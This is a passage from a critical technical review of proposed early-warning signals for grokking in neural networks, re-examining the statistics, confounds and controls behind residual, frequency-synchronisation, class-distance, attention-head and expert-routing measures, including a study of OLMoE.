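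The main rule has a precision of 40%, compared with 29% for flagging every run. Picking ten of the 17 runs at random would catch at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time, so a signal with no predictive value could easily have done as well. The 95% intervals are wide, from 28% to 99.5% for the TPR and from 21% to 79% for the FPR. If the TPR and FPR estimates were exact and only 5% of the runs in a sweep grokked, about 8% of alarms would be correct.

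The median lead time is 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426), excluding one grokking run whose alarm came after onset. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps. The published medians and intervals imply five lead times of about −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps. The average onset was step 3,398, so the four alarms that came before onset had lead times of about 4% to 71% of the average time to onset.

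The longest lead time may not be achievable in live use. If that run grokked near the average step, its alarm is dated around step 1,000, when only two windows were complete. Both would have had to exceed ten times the baseline, so the baseline could not have come from either. Either it came from later in the run, or the alarm is dated before its second window closed. In both cases, a user watching the run would have had less warning.

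### Weight decay separates the same runs

Wang and colleagues trained eight seeds at each of five weight decays (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2), plus one trial run. They left out the runs at a weight decay of 2, which generalised too early to count as grokking. The published counts imply that all five grokking runs in the test had a weight decay of 1 and the other twelve had lower values. A rule that predicted grokking at a weight decay of 1 and no grokking below it, applied before training, would therefore have been right on all 17 runs.

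The test therefore has the same confound as the heatmaps of Notsawo and colleagues and cannot show that the residual adds anything. Comparing seeds at a single weight decay would avoid this. A value around 0.5 may work, since some seeds there might grok within the budget and others might not. In a second set of 16 runs, one run with a weight decay below 1 also seems to have grokked within 6,000 steps.

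The same runs may make the alarm look worse than it is. If the time to grokking is inversely proportional to weight decay, as several theories predict, an average onset of 3,398 steps at a weight decay of 1 implies about 6,800 at 0.5. Kataria's exponent for perceptrons gives about 5,300. The four test runs at 0.5 may therefore have stopped just short of grokking. If all four were among the six false alarms and would have grokked soon afterwards, the alarm's precision would be 80% instead of 40%. Extending the twelve non-grokking runs to 20,000 steps would take 168,000 more steps and would largely settle whether they were going to grok.

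Runs without weight decay are a harder case. Wang and colleagues saw some seeds generalise only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm at step 3,000 of such a run is useless to someone deciding whether to keep training, however the alarm is scored.

### An AUROC that the alarm does not reach

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1. If each of the five grokking runs is paired with each of the twelve others, the grokking run had the higher score in 56 of the 60 pairs. This seems much better than six false alarms in twelve runs, and the two results are inconsistent if they describe the same detector.

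The three published rules give three points that a ROC curve would have to pass through. The TPR cannot fall as the FPR rises, so it is at most 0.40 up to an FPR of 0.25, at most 0.80 from there to 0.50, and at most 1 beyond that. The largest possible area is

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.80.

The 0.93 must therefore come from a different score. Wang and colleagues say only that they ranked whole runs by "residual-based alarm scores", and give no formula. The gap could arise because the TPR counts only alarms that come before onset, while a score for a whole run can also count late ones. All five grokking runs set off the main alarm at some point, so with late alarms included its TPR would be 1 and the cap would no longer hold. In that case, the 0.93 measures how well the residual identifies grokking runs once they have finished, which is easier than warning of grokking in advance.

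This signal's performance depends heavily on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues ranked a pool of 22 runs by the highest residual each reached, and the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than chance. On another pool of 18 runs, a score built from the residual had an AUROC of 0.92. One plausible reason is that some runs have a high residual throughout, and the maximum, unlike the alarm, is not compared with each run's own baseline.

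None of the three rules meets the 5% limit on the false positive rate that Howe proposes. With only twelve non-grokking runs, that limit allows no false alarms.

### Silence on the other seeds

Wang and colleagues also applied the main rule to the second set of 16 runs, which used four seeds from their earlier experiments. Five of these runs grokked. The alarm fired on none of the 16, so its TPR and FPR were both 0. Across both sets, it caught four of the ten grokking runs and raised false alarms on six of the 23 others.

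Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain this, although the paper describes it as sensitivity to the choice of seeds. The alarm fired on 11 of the 17 runs in one set, counting the late alarm, and on none of the 16 in the other. If the 11 alarms were spread at random across the 33 runs, all of them would fall in the larger set about once in 16,000 tries. Something else probably differed between the sets, such as how the software recorded the outputs or where the baseline came from. Until someone finds the cause, a user cannot know which behaviour to expect.

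Mehendale and Chopra (2026) show in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* how strongly an alarm can depend on its baseline. They trained perceptrons on modular addition with 15 seeds, all of which grokked near step 12,600, and with five more seeds on randomly shuffled answers, which have no pattern to generalise. One of their alarms fired when the gradient norm rose three standard deviations above its average over an initial baseline period.

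| Length of baseline period | Alarm before onset | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 steps |
| 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 steps |

The rule in the middle row caught every seed without a false alarm, with a lead fraction of about 20%. It was the only one of 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold to do so, which is why Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory. Because the rule was chosen for its performance on 20 runs, it needs a test on new ones.

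For the residual, the remedy is mostly more runs. Estimating a false-positive rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 non-grokking runs. At 6,000 steps each, they total 576,000 steps, about as many as a single run in Xu's slowest experiment. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* also recommends reporting rates over many seeds and treating a dramatic result from one run as a hypothesis to be refuted.

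### When the residual peaks

A warning signal ought to be strongest before the event, or at least to rise clearly before it. Wang and colleagues measured the peak residual on a subset of their runs, using windows of 500 steps:

| Weight decay | Average peak residual | Average step of peak | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 4,749 | none within 6,000 steps |
| 1 | 0.68 | 4,374 | 3,387 |
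| 2 | 0.61 | 5,124 | 1,539 |

The peak came about 1,000 steps after onset at a weight decay of 1 and about 3,600 steps after onset at a weight decay of 2, by which time the network had long since generalised. Runs that did not grok had the highest peaks. Windows of 250 and 1,000 steps gave the same order.

The residual can still give an early warning if it peaks late, because the alarm depends on when it starts to climb. In the paper's example run, the climb begins before onset. Wang and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.86 between the residual and the change in test accuracy that followed, at a weight decay of 1. But the correlation was 0.54 to 0.60 in runs without weight decay, which did not grok, so much of it may reflect changes that occur in any run.

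One likely cause of high residuals is the division by the size of the signal. The 100 probe examples come from the training set, so their log-probabilities are close to 0 once the network has memorised them. A log-probability that moves from −0.001 to −0.0015 has changed by half its size, although the probability has only fallen from 99.90% to 99.85%. The residual then measures tiny changes in answers the network gets right with near certainty.

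A check on the linear model also suggests this. Wang and colleagues compared the model's prediction of the next recorded state with a guess that nothing would change. At a weight decay of 1, the model's error was 28% of the size of the signal and the guess's error was 38%. Without weight decay, the errors were 31% and 65%. The model had the lower error in both cases, so it captures real structure. But the guess's errors also mean that recordings only two training steps apart typically differed by 38% or 65% of their size, which is easier to explain if the signal hovers near zero. Networks without weight decay become the most certain of their training answers and are also prone to slingshots, so they could have the highest residuals without being about to grok. Plotting the size of the signal next to the residual would test this.

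Wang and colleagues present the residual as a way to flag stretches of training in which the outputs of their modular-arithmetic transformers are changing unusually, so that researchers can examine those stretches with more detailed methods. They say that it is not a universal predictor of grokking and does not replace measurements of weight size. The evidence fits this use better than it fits forecasting, although the late peaks at a weight decay of 2 show that a flagged stretch need not contain the transition.

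The signal also changed with network size. At a weight decay of 1, the average peak was 0.24 in a one-layer transformer half as wide and 0.84 in a three-layer one twice as wide. A peak of 0.24 exceeds ten times the baseline only if the baseline is below 0.024, so the same alarm rule may not fire on small networks. The rule had shorter lead times on modular multiplication than on addition, and it failed in some tests with other primes and training shares.

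### The size of the weights as a rival

The total size of the weights is the obvious alternative predictor, since it is easier to measure and weight decay acts on it directly. On the same 22 runs where the residual's maximum had an AUROC of 0.41, the size of the weights had an AUROC of 0.98 and the change in that size had one of 0.99.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* helps explain such high scores. In perceptrons with fixed settings, grokking came when the size of the weights had fallen to nearly the same value in every run, varying by only 1–2% across a twofold range in the share of data used for training. That value depended on weight decay, at about 63 for a weight decay of 0.3, 55 for 1 and 49 for 3. The size of the weights therefore partly reflects the weight decay, which the experimenter already knows. In a pool where weight decay largely decides which runs grok, weight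 size would score highly even if it provided no new information about any single run.

To compare how early the residual and the size of the weights give warning, Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each, aiming for an FPR of 50% on the second set of seeds, and then tested both on nine other runs. The residual's alarm fired before onset in three of the four grokking runs, with a median lead time of 274 steps. The alarm based on the size of the weights never fired. This may be because the weights typically grow during memorisation and then shrink until the network groks, and an alarm that fires only when they rise above a threshold would miss the fall. The residual therefore had a modest advantage over this particular norm alarm, but the comparison is little evidence of how it would fare against one designed to detect a fall.

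Weight size has another weakness as a predictor of grokking. In Howe's experiments, it forecast well on ordinary runs, but its median warning time dropped to zero when he held the weights at a size where ordinary runs never generalise. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs, about 60% of the delay, but it also failed on the altered runs. The intervention had disrupted the features that kept its false alarms low. The residual has not been tested this way.

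### Does a high residual mean a fragile network?

If the residual marks a real transition, small changes to a network's weights should disrupt it more when the residual is high. Wang and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a weight decay of 1. They changed each network's weights by a small random proportion, in a window with either a high or a low residual, and compared its accuracy over the next 1,000 steps with that of an undisturbed copy.

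| Size of disturbance | Average accuracy gap, high residual | Average accuracy gap, low residual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.7 points | 3.4 points | 3.2 |
| 1% | 9.0 points | 2.9 points | 3.1 |

The threefold difference appears at both sizes, but each cell is based on only four or five runs. Two networks never recovered, one disturbed in a high-residual window and the other in a low-residual window very early in training.

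Doubling the disturbance did not increase the gap in either kind of window, which is odd if the gap measures how far the disturbance pushed the network. The problem may be that the gap is measured in accuracy. Test accuracy climbs steeply near onset, so a slight change in timing looks like a large deviation. If accuracy rises from 10% to 100% over 1,000 steps, a delay of 100 steps produces an average gap of nine points. High-residual windows lie near the climb, so a network there could show a large gap without being otherwise fragile. Measuring how fast the disturbed and undisturbed outputs converge again would distinguish fragility from a shift in timing.

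To check that the residual was not simply a proxy for the size of the weights, Wang and colleagues sorted the disturbed runs again by weight size. With a 1% disturbance, the gap was 4.6 points in windows with large weights and 11.2 points in windows with small weights. When they sorted by residual, the gap was 11.4 points in high-residual windows and 3.0 points in low-residual windows. They conclude that sensitivity follows the residual and not the size of the weights.

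The control is weaker than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues note, weight size and the residual move in opposite directions over time in these runs, so windows with small weights tend to have a high residual. The reversal would be expected if both were tracking progress through training. Small weights predicted a gap 2.4 times as large, compared with 3.8 times for a high residual, but with so few runs the difference between those ratios means little. Comparing windows with similar weight sizes but different residuals would be a better test.

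### Acting on the alarm

A signal that identifies a sensitive moment in training might also identify a good moment to intervene. Wang and colleagues tested this by halving the learning rate once during training, either at step 4,000, at a random step, or when the residual alarm fired. They ran each strategy ten times with a weight decay of 1.

Halving the learning rate when the alarm fired did not reliably speed up grokking compared with the other two strategies. One of the ten runs in the alarm group failed to grok, while all 20 runs under the other strategies grokked. A single failure in 30 runs would fall in the alarm group a third of the time by chance, so the experiment does not show that responding to the alarm made grokking less likely.

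Lowering the learning rate was also an unlikely way to speed up grokking, because it usually lengthens the wait. The comparison at step 4,000 could not have shown a benefit, because it came on average 773 steps after the network had grokked. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay when the alarm fires would better test whether its timing is useful, provided that a control group gets the same change at a random step before onset.

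## Do measurements of a network's internal structure warn earlier?

The signals covered so far measure how the loss oscillates, whether the order of gradient steps matters (the commutator defect), or how predictably the outputs change (the reconstruction residual). None of them measures what the network has learned. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied developed its general method long before its test loss fell, so measuring that method directly might give an earlier warning.

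In an early attempt, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured how much information neurons share and how much appears only when several neurons are read together. They identified phases before grokking that they hoped to use to predict it. Three sets of measurements from 2026 are simpler to compute.

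### Neurons that agree on a frequency

A network can add modulo p by treating each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The numbers can wind around the circle k times, where k is the frequency. In *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, Sivasankar (2026) measured how far a network's neurons share one frequency. Sivasankar later revised the paper and retitled it *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*.

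The measure is the Frequency Synchronization Degree (FSD):

1. Feed the whole addition table to the network and record the activation of each of the 512 neurons in its first feed-forward layer.
2. For each neuron, average the activation over all sums with the same answer, which gives a curve with p points.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each curve and note its strongest frequency.
4. Find the most common of these frequencies and the share m of neurons that have it.

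Then

FSD = (m − c) / (1 − c),

where c is 1 divided by the number of possible frequencies, or 1/48 for p = 97. The FSD is 1 when all neurons share a frequency. Sivasankar counts the network as synchronised at 0.80, which for p = 97 means about 412 of the 512 neurons.

If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, one reading takes about as much as six training steps. However, the reading uses the correct answers for the entire table, including the cells held back for testing.

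Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on 30% of the table with a weight decay of 1, and saved each network every 500 steps. Nine runs learned addition:

| Modulus | Runs | Onset (95% test accuracy) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 71 | 1 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| 97 | 5 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| 113 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 131 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Synchronisation came first in all nine runs, by 1,722 steps on average, with lead fractions from 17% to 75%. The two shortest leads equal one interval between saved networks, so the true gap in those runs could be anything from almost zero to almost 1,000 steps.

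In the run that Sivasankar examines most closely, memorisation gave at least as much warning of grokking as synchronisation did. Training accuracy reached 100% by step 1,000, the paper's main results place synchronisation at step 1,500, and grokking began at step 4,000. The timing of synchronisation is uncertain, because the paper also reports an FSD of 0.84 at step 1,000, already above the threshold, and elsewhere places synchronisation at step 2,500.

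Early synchronisation did not mean early grokking either. Among the five runs with a modulus of 97, the two that synchronised last, at step 2,500, both grokked at step 3,000, while the two that grokked last had synchronised by step 1,500. The weak rank correlation in the revised paper is consistent with this.

### The right frequency for the wrong task

On multiplication modulo 97, the network grokked at step 3,000 but did not synchronise until step 13,000, probably because multiplication has a regular structure only when the numbers are put in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. A network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their positions in that list, 2 and 3, and reading off the fifth entry, 5. Neurons that respond smoothly along this list look irregular when the numbers are in their usual order, so a Fourier transform in that order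 would not reveal the pattern.

The multiplication result shows that FSD needs the right ordering of the answers, and so some idea of how the task might be solved, although Sivasankar describes it as needing no prior knowledge of the network's method. Its timing also depends on the architecture, and in a one-layer transformer synchronisation came 1,000 steps after onset.

The first version of the paper includes one network that never grokked under ordinary training, a transformer with its attention layers removed. It synchronised at step 500 but had not generalised by step 15,000, so the alarm was false. This network is a poor control because its answer comes from the last of three input positions, and without attention no information about the two numbers can reach that position. The neurons' averaged curves would then be flat, and flat curves count as perfect synchronisation if the software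 breaks ties between frequencies the same way for every neuron.

For the revised paper, Sivasankar fixed the threshold and the rules before running larger sweeps. Only one run in those sweeps failed to grok, so the false-positive rate remains unknown.

### Is it earlier than the loss of the hidden method?

Nanda and colleagues had already measured progress toward the general method with two altered losses. The restricted loss keeps only the important frequencies, and the excluded loss removes them, according to a summary by Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. Sivasankar compared FSD with a loss computed from only the seven most common frequencies. Sivasankar calls this a version of the excluded loss, but by these definitions it is a restricted loss.

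FSD reached its threshold before this loss did in all nine runs. In eight of them, the loss crossed its threshold at the same saved step as onset. In the ninth, which used a modulus of 113, it crossed 1,500 steps after onset.

The choice of threshold explains much of this. The loss alarm fired when the loss fell below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6 for the right answer. A network that gives the right answer this much probability will usually choose it, so this alarm can hardly fire before the network generalises. A fairer test would set the alarm to fire when the loss starts to fall. The revised paper withdraws the claim that FSD is the earliest available predictor.

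### Raising the weight decay after the alarm

Sivasankar also tested whether the network had already built its general method when the alarm fired and only needed weight decay to remove the memorised solution. Copies of one network, made at step 1,000, continued training with different weight decays. At weight decays of 1, 2 and 3, grokking came 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps later, so the delay was exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. At 10, training became unstable and the network never grokked.

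The pattern held well for a modulus of 131 (R² = 0.99) and poorly for 53 (R² = 0.49), with one run for each combination. At a modulus of 131 and a weight decay of 5, the network met the alarm condition but did not grok; the alarm does not reflect changes the experimenter makes afterwards.

The experiment shows that weight decay controls how quickly the network groks after step 1,000. Several theories predict this for any network that has memorised its data, whatever its FSD. To link the effect to synchronisation, Sivasankar would also have needed to copy networks that had memorised but not synchronised, and show that stronger weight decay helped them less.

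Other measurements in the paper suggest that the method was still forming. At step 1,000, it took four frequencies to account for 90% of the variation in the typical neuron's averaged curve, but from step 2,500 it took only one. The layer that FSD reads also matters less than the other three main components. Removing its output from the finished network cut accuracy from 99.8% to 88.0%, whereas removing any of the others cut it to 12% or less. Sivasankar withdrew the causal claim in the revised paper.

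### Test examples that cluster by answer

Golwala looked at features just before the output layer. When a network has learned the task, it should place test examples with the same answer close together and those with different answers far apart. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is

ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own centre).

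Suppose there are two answers and one feature. If the examples of one answer have values 1 and 3 and those of the other have values 5 and 7, the centres are 2 and 6 and the ratio is 16/1 = 16. If the values are 1 and 7 for one answer and 3 and 5 for the other, both centres are 4 and the ratio is 0.

The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one separate seed and kept it fixed for every experiment. On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before onset in all eight runs. The lead ranged from 500 to 1,300 steps and averaged 950, with lead fractions of 9% to 24%.

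Unlike FSD, this alarm seems to carry some information about timing. Across the eight runs, the alarm step and the onset step have a correlation of 0.85. Adding 950 steps to each alarm gives a forecast that is off by about 210 steps on average, compared with 350 for guessing the mean onset every time. But the 950 comes from the same eight runs, and the rule does only slightly better than a constant guess on five further runs that Golwala used to test early stopping. It is off by 490 steps on average, compared with 520 for guessing step 5,100 every time.

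Golwala's early-stopping test also shows how close to grokking the alarm fires. Stopping each network 200 steps after the alarm would have left test accuracy at 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Chance is about 1%, so in most of these runs accuracy must have been rising when the alarm fired or very soon after. An alarm set to fire when test accuracy reached 10%, for example, might have fired at nearly the same time using the same test data, but Golwala did not run this comparison. The reported saving of 18.6% of training steps comes from stopping most runs before the network had generalised.

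The lead was longer on harder tasks. It was 32% of the onset step for division and 73% for combining permutations of five objects, each measured on one run. An alarm based on the size of the weights also gave a 62% lead on the permutation task, but on the eight multiplication runs it fired 200 to 900 steps after onset.

### What the baseline does to the alarm

Because the baseline is taken at step 3,000, the alarm cannot fire before then. When Golwala trained on 40% of the table, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm fired at step 3,500. With 50%, both happened at step 3,100. Golwala attributes this to features reorganising and generalising almost simultaneously when data is plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the networks were already generalising when the baseline was taken, so the ratio had less room to grow.

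The threshold also depends on the number of test examples. Golwala uses up to 1,500, or about 15 per answer. The centre of 15 scattered points is an imprecise estimate, so the centres of different answers lie apart by chance. If the features carried no information about the answer, the ratio would be about 2/(n − 1) for n examples per answer, which is 0.14 here and would be about 0.48 with 500 examples in total. A real separation just large enough to multiply 0.14 by 2.5 would multiply 0.48 by only 1.5, and the alarm would not go off.

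Taking readings also slows training. In Golwala's timings, a reading takes 82 to 136 milliseconds and a training step takes 3.3, so a reading every 100 steps adds 25% to 41% to the training time. A reading every 500 steps adds 5% to 8%.

Golwala did not test the alarm on networks that never grok under unchanged settings, so its false-positive rate is unknown. In a separate experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold when the alarm fired, and two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. These two cases are not clearly false alarms, because a lower learning rate delays grokking. Raising the learning rate fivefold at the alarm moved the mean onset of grokking from step 5,567 to step 4,900, but Golwala did not make the same change at other times, so the speed-up may not depend on the alarm's timing.

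### Attention heads that move together and apart

Verma's measurements take much less computation. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each input position draws on the others, and each layer of Verma's standard network has eight heads. The first measurement is the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns, which is 1 when all heads attend to the same positions in the same proportions. The second is how much the heads differ in entropy, which is high when a head divides its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on one position. Both use numbers that the network already calculates, and taking them every ten steps added about 3% to the training time.

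In runs with a weight decay of 1, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to about 0.88 as the heads specialised. The entropy spread grew mostly between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, after the networks had generalised. The measurements track what happens at and after grokking. Verma defines no alarm threshold and reports no lead time.

Verma's controls are far better than those for FSD or ILDR. Of the 210 runs in the main weight-decay sweep, 70 never grokked, and 15 further networks were trained on random answers, so they had no general rule to learn. A simple alarm would fail on these controls. At a weight decay of 10, the heads became exactly identical but the networks did not generalise, so an alarm set at a similarity of 0.99 would have fired on them too. The entropy spread also grew in the networks trained on random answers, peaking at about 0.09, which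 is similar to the level that networks with very small heads reached when learning addition.

Verma used these measurements in a classifier that tried to forecast, at epoch 1,000, how runs would turn out. Verma trained it on 998 runs and tested it on 50 new ones with weight decays of 0.025 and 0.04. Verma's fitted curve puts grokking near epochs 5,800 and 2,800 for those weight decays, so the forecast came well before grokking. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80, which fell short of Verma's target, and a simpler logistic regression reached 0.68. The two head measurements together accounted for about 28% of the first classifier's feature importance, and weight decay alone for 25%. Verma did not report how well the classifier did without the head measurements, so it isn't clear whether they improved the forecast.

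Specialised heads do not appear to be needed for grokking. In 20 runs, Verma reset two of the eight heads to random values when the entropy spread peaked. The peak shrank, but all 20 networks grokked at about the same time as the untreated ones.

### Runs that end too soon

These studies measure a quantity at one moment and treat it as a property of the run. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows that this can be very misleading. Truong tracked the effective rank of the network's number embeddings, which is roughly how many directions they use. In perceptrons trained on modular addition, the rank was often around 50 when grokking began and fell to about 7 with long training. The fall took about 18,000 steps, as long as the wait for grokking to begin.

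A run that stops at onset gives only the first number, and one that stops soon afterwards gives a value still in motion. Truong's procedure therefore does the following:

- It flags a run as censored if the budget ends before the quantity has settled, instead of assigning it a date.
- It sets aside runs that never fully generalise before comparing the others.
- It checks that the final value has levelled off, since some networks reached a plateau and then changed again.
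- It gives no verdict when too few runs remain or when their order is undefined.

Truong's own results show why the last of these rules matters. The time at which the embeddings settled seemed to depend closely on the size of the weights with five settings (rank correlation 0.95), but the correlation was 0.29 with nine.

Studies of alarms should adopt the first rule, as Howe does by separating runs that ran out of time. The second rule suits Truong's purpose of dating changes after grokking, but it would invalidate a test of alarms, which needs the runs that never generalise to count false alarms.

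Truong also found that one architectural detail can decide whether a measurement leads or lags the onset of grokking. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, the embeddings had completed 87% of their compression by onset. Adding only layer normalisation cut this to 25%. An alarm set at half the total compression would fire before onset in the first network and after it in the second. These figures come from few seeds, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

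### Grokking in a language model

Thresholds set on small networks may not work on larger ones. At a weight decay of 1, Verma's networks with 0.82 million weights grokked reliably, but the heads in those with 85 million had become identical by epoch 3,000. Large language models also train on most of their text about once, so they have no long period of repetition after memorising it, and people test them on tasks unlike the training text.

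Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the definition of grokking to language-model pretraining. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They defined grokking as a rise in benchmark accuracy long after the loss on related training text had levelled off.

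This definition differs from the original in two ways. The model may predict a text accurately before training on it, because it has learned from similar texts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The rule also needs the final loss, so nobody can apply it until training ends.

Li and colleagues grouped training texts by when the model memorised them, and benchmark questions by when its answers became correct and stayed so. They paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they show, accuracy jumped after the loss had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. The jumps are sharp partly because each group contains questions that became correct at the same checkpoint. The delays are more informative, because the groups were paired by content, not timing. But the analysis focused on questions that the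 model eventually answered correctly, so it has few examples of memorisation that was not followed by correct answers.

### Following the routes through the model

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them handle each piece of text. Li and colleagues used the router's choices to track generalisation without test data.

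Their first measure, pathway distance, compares the routes of two texts. For each text, they list the experts in each layer in order of importance until the listed experts account for 70% of the routing weight, then join the lists into one string. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, deleting expert 1 makes the two lists match.

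The second measure, pathway consistency, describes how similar a single text's mix of experts is from each layer to the next. The published formula gives a lower score when the mix changes less, yet Li and colleagues report that consistency rises with accuracy. Their correlations therefore seem to use the opposite sign, which anyone repeating the work should check.

Early in training, most texts took nearly the same route through the network. The routes diverged as the model memorised, then converged after the loss had levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this convergence as the model finding methods that several texts can share. It was strongest in the early layers, while in the last layer the routes kept diverging.

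They then calculated the correlation of each measure with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The correlations for the routing measures look far better than those for the losses, but they come from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The rank correlations they also publish exactly match what you would get from four checkpoints each for mathematics and chemistry, five for common sense and six for code, with one tie in each case.

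Over four checkpoints, the number of training steps and any other quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. In the chemistry results, for example, training loss had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, as strong as that of either routing measure, although a higher loss should not go with better answers. Comparing the routing measures with the step count, or following many more checkpoints, would show whether they help predict accuracy beyond what the step count already does.

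Even a perfect correlation would not show that these measures give early warning, because it relates them to accuracy at the same checkpoint and excludes the checkpoints before the rise, when a warning would have to appear. Li and colleagues also set no warning threshold, and they studied a single training run, with no run that failed to generalise for comparison.

### One run with many onsets

An early-warning signal for a small network predicts one event. OLMoE has no single onset from which to measure a lead time, because it memorises different kinds of text at different times and the related abilities follow after different delays.

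Suppose a model learns ten equally large groups of data, which generalise at steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000, and an ideal internal signal jumps from 0 to 1 in each group exactly 1,000 steps before that group generalises. The signal's average over all the data then climbs by 0.1 every 10,000 steps, so an alarm set at 0.5 fires at step 49,000. That is 39,000 steps too late for the first group, 1,000 steps early for the fifth and 51,000 steps early for the last. The average gives a useful warning for only one group, even though the signal comes 1,000 steps early in every group.

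Monitoring each group separately solves this but creates two problems. The researcher has to define the groups before training, whereas Li and colleagues formed theirs according to when memorisation and generalisation had occurred. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of groups. If each of ten group alarms has a false-positive rate of 5% and they err independently, at least one will fire falsely in about 40% of cases where no group generalises.

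Separate groups do have the advantage that a single run could supply many of them, some of which generalise and some of which do not. Training a model of this size hundreds of times with different seeds is impractical. A researcher could add small synthetic groups to the training text, give some of them a rule to learn and others random answers, set the alarm threshold on half of the groups, and then test it on the rest. The random groups would serve as a substitute for the non-grokking runs that Sivasankar's and Golwala's experiments lack, though all the groups would share one set of weights and so would not be fully independent.
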